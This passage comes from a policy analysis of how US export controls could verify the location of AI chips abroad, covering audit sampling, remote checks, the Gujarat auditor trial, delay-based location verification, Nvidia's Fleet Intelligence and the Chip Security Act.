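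These figures imply a price of $50,000 per chip and 840 visits a year at just under $3,000 each. They can also be used to estimate the size of the sites. Seventy visits a month add up to 420 in six months. If there are *N* sites of equal size and each visit goes to one of them at random, the sampling formula, with sites in place of chips, gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/N)^420 that a given site gets at least one visit. That chance is 95 percent when there are about 140 sites, each with a little over 7,000 chips. A mixture of larger and smaller sites could give the same result if the visits favored the larger ones.

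A typical site could easily be smaller. If each site held 2,000 chips, a million chips would occupy 500 sites, and the auditor would have to increase random visits to about 250 a month. A fixed rotation would reach every site twice a year with only 83 visits a month, but the owners would soon work out when to expect the auditor. Supermicro's customer Company-1 allegedly used advance notice to set out replicas.

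Inspectors also cannot always complete their checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers found full compliance in 544 and signs of a violation in 38. They could not complete the other 94, or 14 percent, because, for example, the user was uncooperative, the premises were restricted or they could not locate the company. BIS had picked these cases because they looked risky, and they involved all kinds of goods, so the completion rate might well be higher for AI data centers.

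The table shows how many random visits a month would be necessary for a 95 percent chance within six months, if these problems affected each visit independently:

| Conditions | Visits a month per million chips |
|---|---|
| 140 equal sites, every visit conclusive | 70 |
| 140 sites, 14 percent of visits fail | 81 |
| 140 sites, replicas fool half the auditors | 140 |
| 500 equal sites, every visit conclusive | 250 |
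| 500 sites, 14 percent fail, replicas fool half | 580 |

The adjustment for failed visits is too large if BIS treats an auditor's failure to get in as a reason to investigate. Replicas need a larger adjustment if a display that fools one auditor also fools the next.

Grunewald's estimate also depends on how the chips leave. If a thief removes one chip from a server, the number of servers stays the same. A site with 7,000 chips has nearly 900 servers, so an auditor who opened 59 of them would have less than a 7 percent chance of opening the one with the missing chip. The 95 percent figure therefore makes sense for chips that leave in whole servers, as most did in the documented cases.

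Three thousand dollars would pay for a local inspector for a day or two, but probably not for flights, a count of 900 servers and any follow-up. Even at $30,000 a visit, 580 visits a month would cost about $209 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the chips' price. Grunewald is right that the expense would be small relative to the chips' value.

Finding people to make the visits is harder. The worst case in the table comes to almost 7,000 visits a year, while BIS makes about 1,500 for everything it controls. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for checks after delivery, out of about 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that at least 23 of these checks never took place. BIS's managers learned this from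 the auditors because the bureau's software cannot alert them to an overdue check.

### Checking without a visit

Because BIS has so few inspectors, it could use cheaper checks to decide where to send them. Avellar and Grunewald assess several checks that BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out remotely.

The least intrusive method is to compare export documents for a random sample of chips. The carrier's tracking data are the most useful of these documents because neither the buyer nor the seller produces them. Software could do much of the comparison. But Avellar and Grunewald think the method is practical mainly for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to banned customers, since it doesn't follow chips past the first independent resale.

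Cameras can monitor the chips more closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors once installed remote-controlled ones at missile test stands in Iraq. A data center's owner could replace the live picture with a synthetic one, so Avellar and Grunewald would use cameras that identify themselves cryptographically and place each one in view of another. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so an owner who cheated would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. The IAEA's own cameras are not on the market, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they suggest records its location or the time.

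A fixed camera can show that nobody has taken a rack away but not whether the rack held working chips to begin with, so it is best installed after an inspector has examined the equipment. Cameras also cover only the places where they are installed. The IAEA learned the risk of such limited coverage in Iraq, where its early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect a clandestine nuclear weapons program.

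In a *directed walkthrough*, an employee carries the camera and an auditor elsewhere gives instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to turn left, open the third rack, read out a serial number or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Unexpected requests make it difficult to play a recording or generate a convincing fake in time. A walkthrough needs no permanent equipment, and an auditor could do several in a day. But the auditor can't touch the hardware, so a well-made replica is more likely to go undetected than it would be in person. Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as medium in effectiveness, below in-person visits.

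They give their high rating to another method, *random return requests*. BIS would draw serial numbers from the register and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Officials would examine each chip and return it. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock in the meantime. It would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

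The deadline is short so that meeting it is evidence the chip was already in the country. A smuggler could still fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in an afternoon, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier to reduce the risk of shipment from somewhere else. Getting the chip back would be harder for the smuggler, because it now belongs to a customer who paid a premium for it and would have to pull it out of a working machine. Replicas are also less useful, since officials can test the chip on their own premises. The officials would have to read the chip's built-in identity as well as its label, because otherwise an owner with a few genuine chips left could relabel them to answer any request.

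The number of requests BIS would need depends on what it wants to find. CNAS's target was 90 percent confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 chips in six months. If 10,000 were missing from a register of one million, 230 random requests, or fewer than 40 a month, would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. But to have a 95 percent chance of requesting one particular missing chip, BIS would have to recall 950,000. Random returns can therefore detect large-scale smuggling with few requests, but they are impractical for meeting Grunewald's target, which requires visits that cover a whole site at once.

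The method might also become more awkward with newer equipment. Avellar and Grunewald argue from the low replacement rate of A100s and H100s that returns would be a small burden. In Nvidia's rack-sized Blackwell systems, however, several chips share a board, so returning one would also put the others out of service.

### Auditors that the importer hires

Grunewald proposes addressing the shortage of inspectors by creating a market for audits. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. The firm would write an audit plan for BIS to approve, carry out the visits and report any evidence of diversion to BIS. It could be one of the big accounting firms, a testing company such as SGS or TÜV, a start-up or even a manufacturer.

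BIS could make this a licence condition. It could also create an exception that lets an importer with an approved auditor buy chips without a licence, which would give companies a reason to want the audits. Grunewald estimates that BIS would need three people for two to five months to set up the program and six to 14 people to run it, though he stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. The number of auditors could grow with the number of chips, and competing firms might find cheaper ways to detect diversion.

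Auditors might also compete by being lenient with their customers. An importer that has sold some of its chips will prefer an auditor who doesn't look closely, much as recyclers may prefer an undemanding certification body. BIS could penalize a firm that failed to carry out its plan, but a firm could make every visit on schedule and still ask few questions. Letting manufacturers do the audits would add another conflict, because a manufacturer that exposes a large customer loses that customer's future orders.

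### The trial in Gujarat

An experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the inspected company no longer controls the auditor. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions in three visits a year and report to the state's pollution regulator.

The system already had many of the usual safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and limited it to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants and auditors said a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed their payments reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around $800. At those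 prices, some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other half continued as before. For the plants in the trial group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
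- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

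Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants in the comparison group, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range that makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19 percent of the engineers' readings were in that range.

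Across all the pollutants, auditors in the comparison group falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings. The new arrangements reduced this by about 80 percent. They also reduced pollution from the factories, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the trial group six months after the last audits. This modest improvement came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in the second year had plants in both groups. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' audits across the two groups, the difference in reporting persisted. The same auditors evidently reported more truthfully when the plant could neither choose them nor withhold their pay. Better training or a stricter entrance exam would not have had this effect, since the auditors already knew how to take the readings.

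We can't tell from the trial which change produced the results, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues have some nonexperimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee does little if a plant can pay the auditor extra and nobody repeats the readings. Repeat visits do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win customers, and random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

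The study has other limits that matter for tracking chips. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for that day. Roughly 30 percent of plants submitted no report in a given year, under either arrangement. The auditors in the trial group still weren't fully honest, since 39 percent of their smoke readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings. The plants also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

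### Applying the trial to chip audits

The proposal for export auditors resembles the system that Gujarat had before the trial:

| | Gujarat's usual audits | The trial group | Export auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The importer, from accredited firms |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The importer |
| Control of the auditor | Recertification, limits on repeat work | Independent repeat readings, later tied to pay | Accreditation, approval of audit plans, penalties |

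One experiment with textile factories doesn't prove that chip auditors would lie as often. A large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small laboratory in Surat, and it is easier to establish whether a server is missing than how much smoke a factory emits. But the temptation to lie is also greater, because at $50,000 a chip, one eight-chip server is worth more than 100 times the $3,000 that Grunewald's figures allow for a visit. Anyone who wants importers to choose their own auditors should have to explain why the result would be different.

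Importers could still pay for the inspections without hiring the auditors themselves. They could pay a fixed annual fee for each registered chip into a fund, and BIS could assign the auditors at random. With 580 visits a month at $3,000 each and repeat visits to a fifth of the sites, the fee would be about $25 per chip a year. BIS would need the authority to collect it. Governments that use private firms to inspect goods before shipment have sometimes appointed one firm for a whole country, but more often they have let importers choose from a short list.

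Repeat visits would be more informative for chips than for emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but a chip whose serial number an auditor recorded should still be there days later unless the register shows a move. But the second auditor might be shown the same replicas. Company-1's replicas were allegedly used for inspections in both August and December, and the typical repeat visit in Gujarat came only ten days after the audit. The second auditor should therefore come from another firm and turn on different machines.

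Paying auditors for accuracy would need some adjustment, because an auditor could correctly report that all the chips at an honest data center were present without ever visiting it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by the economist Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something at random to see whether the inspector reports it. BIS could do this by adding to the auditor's list a few serial numbers of chips it knows are elsewhere, which would expose an auditor who confirmed the whole list without looking.

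### Monitors already in place

Some exported AI chips reportedly already have an outside monitor. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia runs a supercomputer called Shaheen III, whose GPU section ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal discloses in *Verifying the Stack* (2026) that it serves as the "Third-Party Security Consultant" there, with the Commerce Department's approval. The firm says the security arrangements come directly from the conditions in BIS's export licence.

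The firm also cites G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, which runs its chips in what the firm calls a "Regulated Technology Environment" validated by the US government. Members of the same consulting team helped design the environment while working for a previous employer.

The two Gulf projects, which Alvarez & Marsal presents as evidence that verification works, show that a buyer will accept an outside monitor to get the chips and can still run a fast computer. A computer's high ranking does not show whether the monitor would notice a missing server. The firm also wants such monitors to become a regular part of export policy, an interest it acknowledges and asks readers to take into account.

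It also concedes that both projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state, years of planning and individually negotiated licence conditions. A reseller's customer with 500 servers in Johor would have none of these advantages. The firm does not settle how governments should accredit the monitors, control their conflicts of interest and decide who is liable when they miss something.

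## Checking a chip's location from its own signals

An inspector or a monitor at a data center has to look at the hardware or trust somebody who has, but a running AI chip can supply some of the evidence itself. In *delay-based location verification*, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be.

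Satellite positioning would be more precise, and it worked well in the trackers hidden in old monitors. But the recyclers didn't know about those trackers, whereas a chip's owner would know about a location check. Faking a GPS signal costs only about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Satellite signals are also too weak to get through data center walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

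### A signed and timed reply

The check has five steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A *landmark server*, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip made the signature.
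5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance and compares the result with the location that the owner declared.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance or reuse an old one. The message doesn't need to contain anything about the work the chip is doing.

In steps 3 and 4, the chip proves its identity through *attestation*, which modern AI chips can already do. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key is already inside its processors. A manufacturer would therefore mainly need to update the chip's firmware, its built-in software, so that the chip can communicate with landmark servers.

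### From milliseconds to kilometers

Suppose the server measures a time *t* between sending the number and receiving the signature. In that time, a signal travels along a cable of length *L* to the chip at speed *v*, the chip takes a time *s* to sign, and another signal travels back:

t = 2L/v + s

The server doesn't know *L* or *s*. But *s* cannot be negative, and the straight-line distance *d* cannot be longer than the cable, so

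d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fiber. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way on average, so the chip is at most 500 km away by fiber. Radio signals can travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so the limit for any route is 750 km. That limit rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and Jakarta, about 900 km away, but not Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away, or Johor, just across the strait.

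| Reply to Singapore within | Limit by fiber | Limit in a vacuum | Ruled out by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Shenzhen |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km | Jakarta, Shenzhen |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Shenzhen |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | None of the three |

A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a nearby chip may also reply slowly because of congested networks or indirect cable routes. A chip that replies in 40 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen or in the next building. The check is therefore useful only if owners have to produce a fast reply and somebody investigates when they don't. If a chip has replied in 4 milliseconds for months and then starts taking 30, IAPS suggests that regulators look into whether it has moved, although the data center may just have changed its network connection.

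A second landmark server can narrow the area. If the chip in the example also answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within a millisecond, it is within 150 km of that city and cannot be in Singapore.

IAPS gives a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods in general. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but often not from Singapore, because the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from central Singapore. A sale between Malaysia and Singapore can be an unlawful reexport.

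According to IAPS, finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world still involves unresolved difficulties, but showing that a chip is not in a restricted country is easier. IAPS thinks chip makers should probably add the ability to show this as soon as possible. How fast the chip must reply depends on the distance to the border. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds cannot be in China, even in Hainan, the southernmost province. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so to show it is not in China, a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city in about 0.9 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply.

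### What a signed reply adds to a certificate

Unlike an end-user certificate, a reply signed with a chip's own key ties a claim about location to a particular device. If the owner of 1,000 chips says they are all in Kuala Lumpur, each chip has to send its own signed reply from there.

This would make replicas much less useful. The replicas allegedly set out in Company-1's warehouse could not have produced the missing chips' signatures. The real chips could have signed, but if they were in Shenzhen, their replies would have taken at least 17 milliseconds to reach Singapore.

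A server can repeat the timing check every day at almost no extra cost, whereas a buyer signs a certificate only once. But only a list such as the proposed BIS register would show that a chip has stopped responding.

### Tests on Nvidia's chips

Supporters of location checks often cite a demonstration on H100s. According to Transformer, it used servers from the commercial service Google Cloud Run as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call it a rudimentary version that worked. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can produce the signed replies and that landmark servers don't need special buildings. But neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald report who ran it, how many chips took part, or how large the errors were, so it is weak evidence of precision. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) still relies on it when calling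 the method one of the most promising solutions.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a method that narrowed the location of a rented B200 to 79 km and that of a rented V100, an older Nvidia accelerator, to 298 km. The V100 result was less precise because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. The method recognizes a chip by a physical fingerprint instead of a secret key because some rented chips do not let their users request attestation. A fingerprint gives weaker guarantees than a key would, and the method works best when the company hosting the chip cooperates.

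Nvidia's own location check is part of Fleet Intelligence, free software for monitoring the chips in data centers. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional install. According to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder, the software can show which country a chip is in by measuring delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. It also uses the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia at first showed the location feature only in private and publicly described the software as a way to monitor "health, integrity, and inventory".

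Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An open-source program on the customer's server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program supports Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But cryptographic attestation works only on the two newer generations. For an H100, Nvidia therefore receives a report from the customer's server without the chip's signature, which is closer to an inventory log than to the check described above. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could fix this, which would be worth doing because many of the chips in the known smuggling cases were H100s and H200s.

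Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies, such as Megaspeed, that specialize in renting out AI computing power. The software would confirm the chips' identity and location during BIS inspections, and Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia did not disclose any penalties for noncompliant customers.

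As of early December 2026, Nvidia had not given a start date either. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the check as combining server readings with communication delays, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish location during an audit. The company says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which shows that large data centers can run it but not how accurately it locates chips. Those GPUs are less than 1 percent of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are operating in approved countries, and customers that installed the software voluntarily are probably not the ones hiding chips.

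### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network estimate matches the 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each per year, that Transformer attributes to IAPS. With a million chips, the upper estimate comes to $12.50 per chip a year, and the network would not have to grow in proportion to the number of chips.

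In its own summary, IAPS gives a much lower total of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. At $25,000 per server per year, that would pay for ten servers for four years, with nothing left for the firmware. The lower total makes sense only for a small network near the riskiest borders, or for one that rents cheap capacity from existing cloud companies, as the H100 demonstration did. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals are the cheapest of the methods Congress is considering, which include inspections and company statements.

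Estimates of how long this would take vary more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible but two to four years away. Nvidia's release of Fleet Intelligence supports the shorter estimate, at least for newer chips with cooperative owners. A treaty between rival governments would need a check that works against an uncooperative state, and developing one could well take longer.

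### Chips that don't answer

The check works only when a chip is installed, powered on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that it would not detect a diversion during shipping or storage. In many known cases, smugglers have taken chips in transit. A server that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Bangkok and then to Shenzhen may never be switched on in a place where its owner would let it respond to the check.

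A deadline for the first reply would partly solve this. If every chip had to reply from its declared address within 60 days of delivery, Company-1 would have had to explain soon after the sale why its servers hadn't replied. A buyer could ask for more time, but an inspector would then know which warehouse to visit and which serial numbers to look for. A missing reply alone wouldn't show whether a chip was in Shenzhen, broken, or in a secure data center that its owner keeps off the internet.

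The result also depends on keeping the landmark servers and the chips' secret keys secure. If somebody takes control of a server, its measurements can't be trusted, and anyone who copies a chip's key can impersonate that chip. A capable owner may also try to manipulate the timing. Avellar and Grunewald propose making this harder by registering each chip at a particular place and putting many landmarks near high-risk countries. Nvidia sells the chips and also runs the servers that receive its system's readings, so it has the same conflict of interest as a manufacturer that audits its own customers. BIS or an independent auditor could run some of the landmarks and compare results.

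Even a perfect location check can't identify who is using a chip. The signal is the same whoever has rented it, so the Blackwell racks that INF Tech used in Indonesia would have passed.

### The Chip Security Act

Before Nvidia had released any location checks, lawmakers began trying to require them. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, described plans for rules to track exported chips and to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. Independent experts told Reuters that the tracking technology already existed.

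The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* of May 2025, which Foster cosponsored, focused on tracking. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exported, reexported or transferred them abroad. Companies with an export licence would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The bill would also have allowed the department to keep a record of every chip's location and current end user. A second stage would have examined further measures, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and to change how illegally acquired chips work.

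U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from 15 July 2025, was easier on the industry. It extended the deadline to a year and accepted several methods besides timed signals, including periodic on-site audits. A company headquartered in the US, or its subsidiary, could instead certify that all its chips were accounted for, provided it kept them under continuous and secure control. The draft also made clear that the bill did not order the department to require new hardware or a *kill switch*, a way to disable a chip remotely.

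The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In June, its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a longer version as an amendment to a larger bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would first require the department to assess possible methods and their costs. The department would have 210 days to report its findings to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue a final rule.

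| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Requirement | Requirement | Assessment of methods and costs |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the check must establish | Location | Location | Whether someone illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods named | None in particular | Audits, certifications, timed signals | Audits, attestations, timed signals |

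What the check must establish has changed. Under the June wording, a chip that moves from Singapore to Malaysia without the required licence could still pass, because neither country is the kind of destination the bill mainly targets. A landmark network that can only rule out China would therefore be enough. The amendment also allows the department to waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and certain other conditions are met.

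Accepting audits makes the bill workable for data centers without an internet connection, but audits have the same problems as inspections. A company could satisfy the law with an announced visit to a warehouse full of replica chips. The final rule may require a report to BIS if a check can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of destinations of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. Otherwise, an owner could explain away a chip's missing replies indefinitely.

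The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little during these negotiations. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

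### Objections to compulsory tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association's chief executive, John Neuffer, also objected to their cost and complexity in DQ India's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

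Foster supports the bill, so his recollection alone doesn't settle whether location checks are feasible. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, since a company is unlikely to impose software on its customers if it thinks the software can't work. It is now hard to argue that the checks are infeasible on newer chips. The objection that they are untested is still partly fair, because nobody has published a trial in which owners tried to cheat. In July 2025, industry groups asked for a technical review before any legislation. The June 2026 amendment partly meets that request by requiring the review after the law passes but before the rule is issued.

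The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that lawmakers could later require kill switches, which hackers might exploit. It points to proposals from the think tanks RAND and CNAS for chips that limit their own use. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies on its page *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

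This reply overstates what the bill does. The clause in the June amendment begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" and then lists kill switches and geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work. The act therefore doesn't order the Commerce Department to require these features, but the clause doesn't forbid the department to require them either. The critics' concern about later laws has some basis, because Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose next year that every advanced chip verify a licence before going online. But a chip can give timed replies without any means of shutting it down, so these objections don't show a flaw in that method. The more immediate security risk is that the monitoring software and its servers could have ordinary bugs, like any other software with access to many data centers.

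The objection about trust is harder to assess. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote shutdown function (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate is different because foreign buyers would see it as a sign of growing US control over American AI technology. Some might eventually turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

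Supporters answer that the owner, not the US government, would prove where the chips are. The Center for AI Safety adds that owners could choose audits if they wanted to keep a data center offline. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the checks would help American companies sell more chips abroad, because the US government could be confident about where they went. The June amendment partly supports this argument, since it calls for the Commerce Department to recommend looser export controls for chips with suitable mechanisms. A data center in Malaysia, which now needs a licence for most purchases, might well accept a daily location check in exchange for faster deliveries.

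China complained when no law required tracking, so dropping the bill would not necessarily have reassured Beijing. Neither side has much evidence of how buyers outside China would react. Nvidia's new requirement may provide that evidence sooner than the act, once neoclouds in Asia and Europe have to install the software or find another supplier.
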